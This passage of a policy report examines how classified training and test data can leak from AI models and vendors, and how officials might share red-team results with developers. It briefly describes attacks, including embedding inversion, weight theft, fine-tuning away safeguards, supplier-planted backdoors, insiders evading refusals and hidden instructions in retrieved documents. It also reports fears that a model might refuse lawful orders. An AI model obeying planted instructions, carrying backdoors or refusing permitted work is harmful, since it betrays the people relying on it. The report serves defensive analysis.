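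The method recovers what the images in a category have in common, and here each category was one person. Applied to a detector's "truck" category, it would produce something like an average truck, which isn't secret information. The risk would be much greater for a category that held only pictures of one prototype missile launcher.

In 2022, Haim and colleagues recovered individual training pictures from the weights of small networks that had been trained on only a few hundred pictures to tell vehicles from animals. The hypothetical detector was trained on 100,000 pictures and has room to store about five of them uncompressed, so an attacker should expect to recover very few.

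Text is more vulnerable in systems that search documents, which commonly convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 92 per cent of 32-token passages exactly from their embeddings. A token is a word or part of one, and 32 are enough for a name and a meeting place. A search index built from Secret reports therefore needs the same protection as the reports.

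Stealing the weights makes most of the other attacks easier. The thief can query the model without limit, and nobody logs the queries or filters the answers. The thief can also fine-tune the model, which may remove the safeguards its developer trained into it.

It is hard to steal a complete large model by querying it. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 querying two small OpenAI models through the public interface, and recovered only the final layer of each. Enemies are more likely to get complete weights from a crashed drone, an insider or a badly protected server.

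### Differential privacy and what it costs

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about a single training record, whatever method the attacker uses. Engineers add randomness to the training so that the finished model would be almost as likely to turn out the same way without that record. A training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record and any set *S* of possible results,

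Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The number *ε* (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, to a factor of at most e^*ε*. This factor is about 1.1 at *ε* = 0.1, 2.7 at *ε* = 1, and nearly 3,000 at *ε* = 8. The number *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for results that break this limit. Engineers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records, because a larger value could permit a procedure that published a few records outright.

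The same inequality limits membership inference, because the true-positive rate can't exceed e^*ε* times the false-positive rate, plus *δ*. If the enemy accepts false alarms on 0.1 per cent of its orders, *ε* = 2 limits the true-positive rate to about 0.74 per cent. Attack B would then find, on average, less than one of the 100 stolen orders instead of ten. At *ε* = 8 the inequality allows almost any rate, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection, although real attacks usually fall far short of the limit.

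To do this, engineers limit how much each example can influence each adjustment of the weights, then add random noise to the total. The noise tends to blur rare details first, which is a problem for a detector that has to learn to recognise a launcher from 30 pictures.

In 2022, De and colleagues measured how much accuracy image classifiers lose under private training. On a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, private training at *ε* = 8 reached 81.4 per cent accuracy, while ordinary training commonly exceeds 95 per cent. The loss was much smaller when they first trained a model on other pictures without protection and applied privacy only in the second stage. On the large ImageNet collection, this method reached 86.7 per cent at *ε* = 8, 4.3 points below the best unprotected result at the time. A defence organisation could likewise train a model on public pictures first, then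 use private training on secret ones.

Language models lose more usefulness when they are trained with differential privacy from the start. Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion weights and an *ε* of at most 2, in 2025. Google found no detectable memorisation, but judged the model roughly as useful as unprotected models from five years earlier.

Differential privacy protects individual records rather than the facts that intelligence officers mostly need to protect. If the remark about the third sheet appears in 40 documents, the guarantee for all 40 together is roughly 40 times weaker, so an *ε* of 2 becomes 80, which gives no meaningful protection. A model may still learn a fact that many reports repeat, because training is meant to teach it repeated patterns.

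### Deduplication, filters and unlearning

Removing repeated text before training can reduce how much a model memorises. Lee and colleagues found in 2021 that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a public collection of web text. After they removed duplicates, their models produced memorised text about a tenth as often, with no loss of accuracy. Any programme that trains on secret text should probably do this first. But the usual methods look for matching strings of words, so they would miss two officers' summaries of the same report if the wording differed.

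An output filter compares a model's answers with a list of protected text and blocks matches. Ippolito and colleagues built one in 2022 that blocked every verbatim copy, but the model still produced the same content with small changes. Refusals by the model also have mixed results. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of a book, which limited the leak to 4 per cent of the text, but a single chapter of a war plan could be enough for an enemy.

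Unlearning is an attempt to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model. A programme might need it if someone mistakenly put a Top Secret report into a Secret training set. The reliable method is to retrain the model without the report, but that can be very expensive for a large model, so researchers have looked for ways to adjust the existing weights.

These shortcuts can fail after an ordinary engineering step. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested models from which certain texts had supposedly been removed without damaging the models' other abilities. The models retained an average of 21 per cent of the removed knowledge. When the researchers stored each weight with only four bits, as engineers often do to fit a model on a small computer, the figure rose to 83 per cent. A team that checked for leaks in the data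 centre and then compressed the model for a vehicle could bring back the report it had removed, so it needs to test the version that will go into the field.

### One model for users with different clearances

An attacker can be an insider. In March 2026, Aalok Mehta warned that staff could see too much if the whole Defense Department shared one model. Engadget explained that the information was unlikely to reach the public because the models would be separate military versions.

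In an ordinary filing system, software checks a person's permissions before opening a folder. But a model trained on Secret reports about Iraq and Top Secret reports about China uses the same weights for every user and every question. The software has no reliable way to tell which reports an answer depends on, so it can't check whether the user may read them. Developers can train the model to refuse certain questions, but the experiments with books show how unreliable refusals are. Staff are also well placed to get around refusals, because they have accounts, plenty of time and a good idea of what to ask.

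A model can leak information without anyone intending it. For example, an analyst cleared for Iraq might ask which missiles a militia could buy, and the model might give an answer that only a source inside a Chinese factory could have supplied. The analyst and the security office might not notice.

The department could train a separate model for each set of permissions. With ten restricted subject areas there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, so it would have to settle for a few broad groups. Each model would also contain less information. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst quoted by German, calls the problem "kind of a Catch-22", because a model with too much data holds too much information and one with too little can't do its job. The Decoder reported that the Pentagon would first test how well models performed with unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. The department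 could use that stage to plant invented records in the data and count how many leak.

Another solution, called retrieval-augmented generation, is to keep secrets out of the model's weights and supply documents only when a user asks a question. In German's example, an analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. Software searches a secure library for documents she is allowed to read and passes the relevant extracts to a commercial model on secure servers. The model uses them to write an answer, and the system often erases the exchange when the session ends. If she asks about China, the search finds no classified documents, and the model was never trained on any.

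This is safer because the check happens before the model receives any text. No prompt can extract a report that is in neither the weights nor the search results. A system that gives the model everything and tells it to withhold some of it lacks this protection.

Retrieval has weaknesses of its own. If someone files a report under the wrong label, every user of that library can find it. The model may combine several permitted extracts into a conclusion that the user isn't cleared to know. An enemy may also plant a document with a hidden instruction that makes the system send retrieved extracts to someone else. A red team can at least test the permissions fairly directly, by logging in with a low clearance, asking for documents it knows are off limits, and counting how many it gets. It can't test a trained model as directly, because no list exists of everything the model might have absorbed.

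German reported that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, had attracted more than a million users but handled only unclassified work. Officials said they wanted AI tools at every classification level but gave no timetable.

### Prompts and logs kept by vendors

A red team may use a commercial model, for example to write attack software or to summarise a week of failed detections. Each prompt can leave a copy of the team's work with the vendor. The March notice from ISOO describes "asymmetric" AI systems, which take in outside information but don't pass a user's information beyond the session or another boundary set by the administrator. If that boundary includes the vendor's servers, the vendor may still hold the prompts.

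In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping customers' exchanges with its Fable model for 30 days, including those of businesses whose contracts had promised it would keep nothing. Under its general policy, it could hold flagged material for up to two years, and approved reviewers could read it through a logged process, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

Several defence contractors objected. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears* reported that Palantir, Nvidia, Booz Allen Hamilton and others were demanding new guarantees or using the models less. According to Li Jia's *AI数据隐私担忧升温*, an account of that report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Booz Allen had banned staff from using Fable in work on its proprietary cybersecurity software. Palantir had stopped offering Fable through its platform and wanted a promise of zero retention that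 Anthropic couldn't later withdraw. Li also reports that Northrop Grumman had long run open models on servers with no internet connection, and hosted some vendors' models on its own machines.

Their main fear was that vendors would train on their intellectual property. Anthropic and OpenAI both replied that by default they do not train on the content that such customers supply. They do collect metadata, or information about how customers use a service. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises this data and doesn't train on it. OpenAI's position is less clear. It told customers that it used metadata to understand how people use its services, but Li reports that its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said some metadata helped to improve models. Metadata can reveal a good deal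 without any text. For example, a sudden burst of night-time queries from a drone company after a range test would suggest that the test had gone badly.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company wanted the logs. Attackers can spread a cyberattack over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and immediately deletes it may never detect the pattern. The company therefore proposed to leave the logs in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Automated software would scan them and send any warning to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. Eligible customers would have zero retention until this was ready. Li notes that customers had to apply for this option and that Anthropic kept the right to cancel it. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable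 model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that customers could store their own prompts and responses by 23 November.

OpenAI offers approved business customers zero retention on its most capable models and has described a similar scanning system. According to the comparison of the two policies, both designs require software written by the vendor to decrypt the text before scanning it. A promise that no employee will read the logs is therefore weaker than a promise that the vendor can't read them. When the comparison appeared in September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

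Thieves and courts can also gain access to logs. In 2025 the court hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never stored their data. Neither company has said whether a court could reach logs a customer holds on its own servers.

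The ARC Prize Foundation, which measures AI systems with questions it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because the retention rule would have kept the questions on Anthropic's servers. A defence red team has more to lose, since its prompts may reveal which weakness it suspects or which enemy method it is copying. ISOO's rule bars agency staff from entering classified information or CUI into such a system, but a contractor's private notes on its own product may be neither. If the contractor runs the model on its own disconnected server, the prompts may still be logged, but the contractor decides who can read the log and when to delete it.

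## Deciding what a commercial developer may receive

After classifying a test result, officials still have to decide whether the developer may see it. The frames in which the invented drone missed its trucks may be Secret, but a company can receive Secret material if the right official agrees and the company qualifies. The official has to settle what the engineers need, whether something less sensitive would do, who may release it, whether the company is fit to hold it, which terms bind the company, and what happens to the material afterwards. It makes sense to start with what the engineers need, because they may not require clearances if they can work from a less sensitive version.

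### From the engineers' request to the release

Engineers will tend to ask for all the frames, the flight logs and the file for the printed pattern. To repair the detector, they have to reproduce the failure and later check that it is gone. For that they might need 200 frames with the correct labels and the height of the sun. They don't need the drone's position, the date, the unit that flew it or the intelligence report that led the red team to the printed sheet.

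The official then looks for a less sensitive way to share the finding. The red team could lay the sheet over a truck again and photograph it with a shop-bought camera, so that the pictures reveal nothing about the drone's camera. The new pictures may not fool the detector in the same way, but the team can check by running the detector on them before sending them. A written description would be safer still, unless it revealed the secret detail about the low sun.

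Different officials control the release of different parts of the file. The drone's programme office can usually release the frames to a cleared company that needs them for its contract. The intelligence agency that wrote the report on the brigade can mark it to forbid sharing without the agency's consent. If an ally's camera took some of the frames, the ally also has a say in their release. The red team holds all of this material but cannot lower its classification to get round a refusal.

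If the company qualifies, the contract has to state what it may do with the frames, including whether it may use them to improve its other products. That term is easily forgotten, but if an engineer adds the frames to the company's general training set, they will be used to train every later customer's detector.

The official should also decide at the start who keeps the retrained weights. Under American industrial security rules, a company may normally keep classified material for two years after a contract ends, unless the agency objects. After that, it can return or destroy a disk of frames, but it cannot reliably remove what the weights have retained from them. The simplest precaution is for the government to hold the retrained weights from the beginning.

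### How a company qualifies

A company needs a facility clearance to receive classified information, even if some of its engineers hold personal clearances. This is a finding by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency that the company is eligible for access to information up to a certain level. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and show that it needs access. Its senior managers also need personal clearances, which normally only US citizens can get. The company needs separate approvals to store classified material on its premises and to use each classified computer system. A cleared company with neither approval may have to send its engineers to a government site to look at even 200 pictures.

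The agency also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. The company declares its foreign shareholders, lenders, directors and sources of income. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no seat on the board, a formal resolution excluding the investor from classified work may be enough. A foreign parent company may have to hand its voting rights to cleared American citizens, who then run the subsidiary largely without it. AI companies raise capital often and from many countries, and a large new investor can reopen the review.

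For each classified contract, the agency completes a DD 254, the contract security classification specification. It records the clearance the company needs, whether the company may store classified material or only view it elsewhere, which special categories (such as intelligence or NATO information) it may see, and which classification guides apply. Prime contractors issue the same form to their subcontractors. A badly written DD 254 can delay a repair. If officials wrote it for a company hired only to deliver a detector, and left out test results, the company's security officer has good reason to refuse frames from the tests until someone amends the form.

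The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) covers the unclassified networks on which contractors keep sensitive government information. It has three levels:

- Level 1 is for ordinary non-public contract information. It has 15 basic requirements, and the company checks its own compliance every year.
- Level 2 is for CUI. It has 110 requirements, and for many contracts an outside assessor must check them every three years.
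- Level 3 is for the CUI that state-backed hackers are most likely to want. It adds 24 requirements and an assessment by the government.

The Pentagon began writing these levels into contracts in November 2025 and scheduled the wider use of outside assessors for November 2026. A certificate is evidence about a company's networks, but not about whether the company's model will memorise its training data.

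The British system checks much the same things:

| What officials check | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Personal clearance, normally for citizens only | Security Check for regular access to SECRET, Developed Vetting for TOP SECRET |
| Company and premises | Facility clearance, with separate approval for storage | Facility Security Clearance, for holding SECRET or above on the company's own premises |
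| Ownership | Foreign-ownership review | Review during clearance; ministers can also block or attach conditions to takeovers in sensitive sectors, including AI |
| Ordinary networks | CMMC | The Ministry of Defence's Cyber Security Model, which sets controls according to the contract's risk |
| Secrets in the contract | DD 254 and classification guides | Security aspects letter |

British companies also need a sponsor for a facility clearance. A developer that handles only OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material doesn't need that clearance, so a British official who can get the test results down to that level saves the company a good deal of time.

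### Section 1513 and AI suppliers

CMMC protects information that the government gives to a company or that the company produces under a contract. A developer's weights and training code may fall into neither category, although an enemy who stole them could use them to design better attacks. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence act that became law on 18 December 2025, addresses this. It orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a cyber and physical security framework for the AI that the department acquires, and then to require contractors to follow it.

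The material contractors must protect includes source code, weights, training methods, development data, and the software used to evaluate whether a system is trustworthy. A private red team that develops attack software under a Pentagon contract could therefore fall under the rules. The framework must address poisoned data, tampering, insider threats, theft and accidental exposure. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the networks the government uses for intelligence, military command and weapons. A company might therefore have to guard unclassified weights almost as if they were classified.

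Congress also told the department to weigh these benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, to fit the rules to each contractor's task, and to consult industry and universities. As far as possible, the framework must extend existing schemes such as CMMC.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The department only had to send Congress a progress update by 16 June 2026, and it doesn't have to publish that update, so outsiders may not learn how far the work has got. Until the department changes its procurement rules or takes similar action, section 1513 places duties on the department, and suppliers are bound only by their existing contracts. CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and became final in autumn 2025. If the AI rules take as long, they will arrive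 in about 2031.

### Weighing a better repair against a leak

Suppose the drone's developer qualifies, and the official can send it a written description, staged photographs from a shop-bought camera or the original frames. A successful repair would save equipment worth $40 million over the next year. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Description | Staged photographs | Original frames |
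|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the repair works | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Expected value of the repair | $12m | $24m | $28m |
| Cost of preparing the material | $0 | $1m | $0 |
| Damage if the material leaks | $0 | $10m | $200m |
| Expected damage at a 2% chance of a leak | $0 | $0.2m | $4m |
| Net value | $12m | $22.8m | $24m |

The original frames are worth slightly more. If *p* is the chance of a leak, the frames are worth 28 − 200*p* and the photographs 23 − 10*p*, in millions of dollars, so the photographs are the better choice once *p* exceeds about 2.6 per cent. If the team couldn't stage any photographs, the frames would be worth more than the description until *p* reached 8 per cent. An official who overlooks the photographs would therefore accept about three times as high a chance of a leak.

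The chance of a leak affects the answer most because it is the hardest number to estimate. The frames' value would rise by $4 million if they raised the chance of a repair to 80 per cent, and fall by $4 million if they raised it only to 60. But a careful official might put the chance of a leak anywhere between 0.2 and 20 per cent, so the expected damage could be anywhere from $0.4 million to $40 million. Leakage tests on the retrained model provide part of the estimate, but they don't cover leaks through a hacked laptop or a disloyal employee.

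The damage from a leak also depends on what the enemy already knows. The enemy brigade has a salvaged camera, so it would learn little about the resolution from the frames. If that cuts the damage from $200 million to $20 million, sharing the original frames is the best choice unless the chance of a leak is above 50 per cent. Asking the intelligence staff about the crash may be more useful than spending another month inspecting the developer's offices.

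Officials may not follow this calculation even when the estimates are good. An official who releases frames that later leak can expect an inquiry, while one who refuses is unlikely to be blamed if the drone misses a truck six months later. These incentives favour refusal, even when the expected loss from leaving the detector unrepaired is much larger than the expected loss from releasing the frames.

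### Data from Salisbury Plain and from Ukraine

A British trial is an example of generous sharing. In December 2022 Dstl described how it had placed tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and armoured personnel carriers among ordinary vehicles and buildings in five areas of its range around Salisbury Plain. Thales, MBDA, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin and Frazer-Nash recorded the military vehicles with visible-light and infrared sensors, sometimes through camouflage, smoke or other obscurants. The companies gave the dataset to the Ministry of Defence, which owns it, but kept access to it to train their own algorithms. The ministry planned to share it with other defence suppliers.

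The ministry could share these pictures because it controlled the scene. Dstl's staff drove and positioned the vehicles, so the pictures showed no real operation and revealed no intelligence source. All five firms were also established defence suppliers. The pictures could still be sensitive, since they show how well particular sensors detect particular vehicles through camouflage. Dstl does not say on what terms the firms kept the data or whether they must ever delete it.

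In January 2026 Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, opened a data room built with Palantir's software, where Ukrainian developers can train and test models on battlefield recordings. The first collections were visible-light and thermal images of aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones, which Ukraine wants its interceptors to recognise without a pilot's help. In March the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukraine would let allies train models on its data too, without giving them direct access to sensitive databases.

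The British companies kept recordings, so the ministry depends on their security and on the contract. Ukraine brings the developers to the data, which makes it harder to copy a video but doesn't prevent a model from learning something sensitive from it, so whoever runs the data room has to decide which trained weights may leave. Ukraine also has more to gain from moving fast, because a better interceptor can save lives the same month. The damage from a leak may shrink with time, since footage loses some of its value as Russia changes its drones. A peacetime ministry that plans to use the same camera for 20 years could reasonably be stricter.

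Neither arrangement was designed for sharing the results of adversarial tests. Pictures of tanks help a developer train a detector, but a list of the pictures that defeated the detector would also show an enemy how to hide. A ministry may therefore have good reason to restrict the list even if it shares the training pictures freely.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company can lose the government's trust even after passing all of its initial checks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and designated it a supply-chain risk eight months later.

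In the dispute over terms of use, the Pentagon wanted its AI contracts to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

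Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, feared that the software might refuse an order in the middle of a fight. He also worried that a rogue developer could poison a model or train it to hallucinate on purpose (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Until shortly before then, Claude had been the only model authorised in classified settings. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. He argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on.

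After the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the use of Claude in the operation. Anthropic called the inquiry routine, but it damaged trust because Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. A developer has ordinary engineering reasons to ask how customers use its model, since it cannot test for conditions it doesn't know about. Under need-to-know rules, however, it may not be entitled to the answer.

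In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth excluded Anthropic under two laws, and the two courts that reviewed his decisions reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage it, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
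| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin found the designation unlawful on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September |

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a proper hearing beforehand. She said the Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason was distrust of the company. She noted that on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were very close to a deal.

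The appeals court gave the Pentagon more deference. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and subversive acts. CCIA, a technology trade association, agrees with her and filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

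The courts also differed over how much a supplier can do to a model the customer already has. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic could not change a deployed model, shut it down or see the department's prompts. To alter the model's behaviour, the company would have to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers would test before use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit majority's reply that the department will need new versions and can't use AI that stays "trapped in amber".

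Both points are sound, but they apply to different periods. A supplier in a dispute with the Pentagon can't sabotage a model already running on a sealed network, though it could train unwanted behaviour into a later version. Testing before deployment reduces that risk but can miss a backdoor. Other suppliers' later versions carry the same risk, so the argument supports careful testing of every supplier's models at least as strongly as it supports excluding one supplier.

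Lin's order also gives a rare public description of what a developer learns from the Pentagon's tests. Anthropic only responded to the department's feedback and requests, and neither performed nor supervised the evaluations of its models. This protected secrets, but the engineers had to depend on someone else's account of each failure. Officials who distrust a supplier will tell it even less about the flaws they find, and its repairs will probably be worse.

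Michael's reasons, as the two courts describe them, were mostly about who controls the software and did not include any claim that Anthropic had mishandled classified information. An official deciding whether to release test results to a company would ask a narrower question, whether the company would lose or misuse them. A company might keep secrets safely and still be a supplier that the military doesn't want to depend on.

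The department moved its work to other companies while the cases went on. In May it signed agreements to put technology from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection on its classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, according to Vincent. He said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The department had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was built into so many systems, according to Jeong Seung-pil's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean account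 of the same report.

Using several suppliers makes the military less dependent on any one of them, but it also means more companies may need to hear about a flaw. If one attack works on five companies' models, the official has five release decisions to make. If all five are told and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking the information, the chance of at least one leak is nearly 10 per cent.

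On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

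### How entry rules favour established firms

A start-up that wants to repair a classified system needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance, but agencies in a hurry prefer companies that already have one. SABER required Secret storage before any award. If vetting takes 18 months, as it did for Anthropic, the printed sheet that defeated the drone will be long out of date by the time the engineers see it.

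Many of the costs are also nearly the same for companies of any size. When the Pentagon wrote the CMMC rules, it estimated that an outside Level 2 assessment and the related paperwork would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. Each year, that is 1.7 per cent of revenue for a start-up with annual revenue of $2 million, but 0.002 per cent for a company with $2 billion. These figures leave out the cost of bringing the network up to standard, which is often greater.

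The Anthropic case adds a legal risk. CCIA warns that the D.C. Circuit's reading of the law leaves technology suppliers unsure which contract terms could get them excluded. Although Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, it could still pay for two lawsuits at once. A company with 20 employees would probably accept whatever terms the Pentagon offered or stay out of defence.

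The seven companies that reached classified networks in May fit the pattern fairly well. Six are among the best-known technology companies. The seventh, Reflection, is a start-up, but it had raised $2 billion the year before in a round led by Nvidia.

There is still a serious security case for the rules, because an enemy looking for a list of a drone's weaknesses will target the least protected company that has it. In 2016 hackers spent months inside the network of an Australian aerospace subcontractor with about 50 employees. They took some 30 gigabytes of data, including material on the F-35 fighter. One person ran the company's computers, and its internet-facing systems still used default passwords. None of the stolen data was classified, so a facility clearance would not necessarily have protected it, but a CMMC-style inspection should have caught the passwords.

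Large companies aren't always safer, because they have more employees, offices and subcontractors through which secrets can leak. The case for setting minimum standards is therefore stronger than the case for favouring big suppliers. An official can keep those standards and still make it easier for small developers to qualify by sharing less sensitive material. If a small developer can make almost as good a repair with the staged photographs as with the original frames, it might need only a CMMC certificate, or just an ordinary contract.

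## Ways to test without handing over secrets

An official who gives the developer original frames instead of staged photographs gets a better repair but risks a worse leak. The red team and the developer can sometimes avoid much of this trade-off by arranging the test differently, although every arrangement still passes some information between them, even if only a score. The developer can bring its model to the secret data, or send a few cleared engineers to look at the failures. The government can keep its test pictures and return only a score, or replace them with artificial ones. Special hardware or cryptography may let the two sides run a test together without either seeing the other's material.

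### Moving the model to the data

In the simplest arrangement, the developer delivers a copy of its model's weights to computers the government has approved for classified work. A cleared red team runs the model there on the real frames, so the frames don't have to leave those computers. This gives the most direct evidence, because the team tests the actual model on the actual data. If the developer allows it, the team can also use the weights for white-box attacks.

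Installing a classified copy of the model is a risk for the developer, because its weights sit on somebody else's computers. The developer may insist on a sealed installation that the red team can query but not open, which limits the team to black-box testing. If the developer updates its commercial product every month but the classified copy only once a year, the red team may also spend months finding faults that the developer has already fixed. Officials must still decide what to release, because the developer learns nothing about the remaining faults until an official releases a description of them.

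Another company often runs the secure platform, and that company must be trustworthy too. Nicolas Chaillan, whose platform Ask Sage serves thousands of Defense Department teams, estimated in Fortune (2026) that the market for helping the government use AI securely is worth about $2 billion.

The Pentagon's agreements of 1 May 2026 allow many more commercial models onto classified networks. The War Department's (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists Oracle as well as the seven companies that officials announced first. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), the agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle data up to Secret, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Some companies were still finalising their contracts. Federal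 News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) notes that officials gave no date for the models' arrival.

The announcement covers use of the models but doesn't mention red teams. In July Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had given Congress no meaningful details of its testing and safeguards. She asked for the full contracts and an explanation of how the department compares different companies' models. Officials' public comparisons have been informal. In September, Emil Michael told reporters that users of Palantir's Maven software liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found Grok faster than both, as Vincent reported. Those comparisons of speed and popularity don't show how a model behaves when an intercepted message contains a hidden instruction.

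A secure environment may also lack the tools that testers need. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Grok and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil on 31 August with approval for sensitive unclassified data. The following month an official complained to Vincent that the platform had no API access, so users' own programs could not send it requests. Red teams normally send attack prompts automatically. A tester typing one prompt a minute would need about 170 hours to send 10,000. The department's own red teams may have better access than ordinary users.

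### Cleared engineers

A developer can send people as well as weights. In the drone case, a cleared engineer could look at the frames with the red team and perhaps see within an hour that the detector relies on a truck's shadow, which the printed sheet breaks up when the sun is low. A government tester who knows the model only from outside might take weeks to work that out.

When she returns to her office, she can't tell her uncleared colleagues what she saw, even though they have to make the repair. If she asks them for 5,000 training pictures of covered trucks just after sunrise, she reveals that the failure involves low sun. She and the red team need to agree beforehand on what she may request. She could hide the relevant hour by asking for pictures from every hour of the day, much as a red team flies decoy patterns. She will also still remember what she saw when she works for other customers.

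The contracts that Biddle described allow a lot of this kind of contact. Under agreements from July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI could receive benchmark datasets for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract places company engineers with military users, including at combatant commands (the headquarters that direct operations). The government redacted the amendment's entire section on system oversight, so outsiders can't tell whether those engineers see the results of adversarial tests.

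Company staff also have a reason to judge their own product leniently. The contracts ask the four companies to forecast the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own risks. Her objection applies less to an engineer who explains a failure than to one who decides whether a result counts as a failure, so a government team can use the company's diagnosis and do the scoring itself.

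### Training copies on classified data

The Pentagon's March 2026 plan would go further by letting companies train copies of their models on classified data in accredited data centres. The Decoder noted that previously known contracts had allowed training only for older computer-vision models and on commercially available data. According to Engadget, a model trained on classified data could give better answers about situations that resemble past ones the public never heard about.

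The planned safeguards (government ownership of the data, very limited access for company staff and a first trial on unclassified material) mostly protect the data before and during training. Because models can memorise some of their training data, the department would also have to control who uses the trained model.

A red team at such a centre could find a failure, add the failed frames to the training set, retrain the model and repeat the test without sending a frame outside. The company's engineers would not see the secret pictures, but they could write the training code using public ones, have a cleared operator run it on the secret ones, and work from the error counts that came back. The repaired weights would have to stay inside too, so the department would need to train and test again whenever the company released a new version. If that took six weeks and new versions came every three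 months, soldiers would be using an outdated model nearly half the time.

Public documents don't show whether any of this training has begun. The May agreements cover deployment, and their announcement doesn't mention training on classified data. Engadget had named OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants, and both now have agreements for classified networks (xAI as part of SpaceX), so the department has suppliers if it goes ahead. It has moved gradually on simpler matters, and the two models that joined GenAI.mil in August were still only for unclassified work.

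### The nuclear classifier

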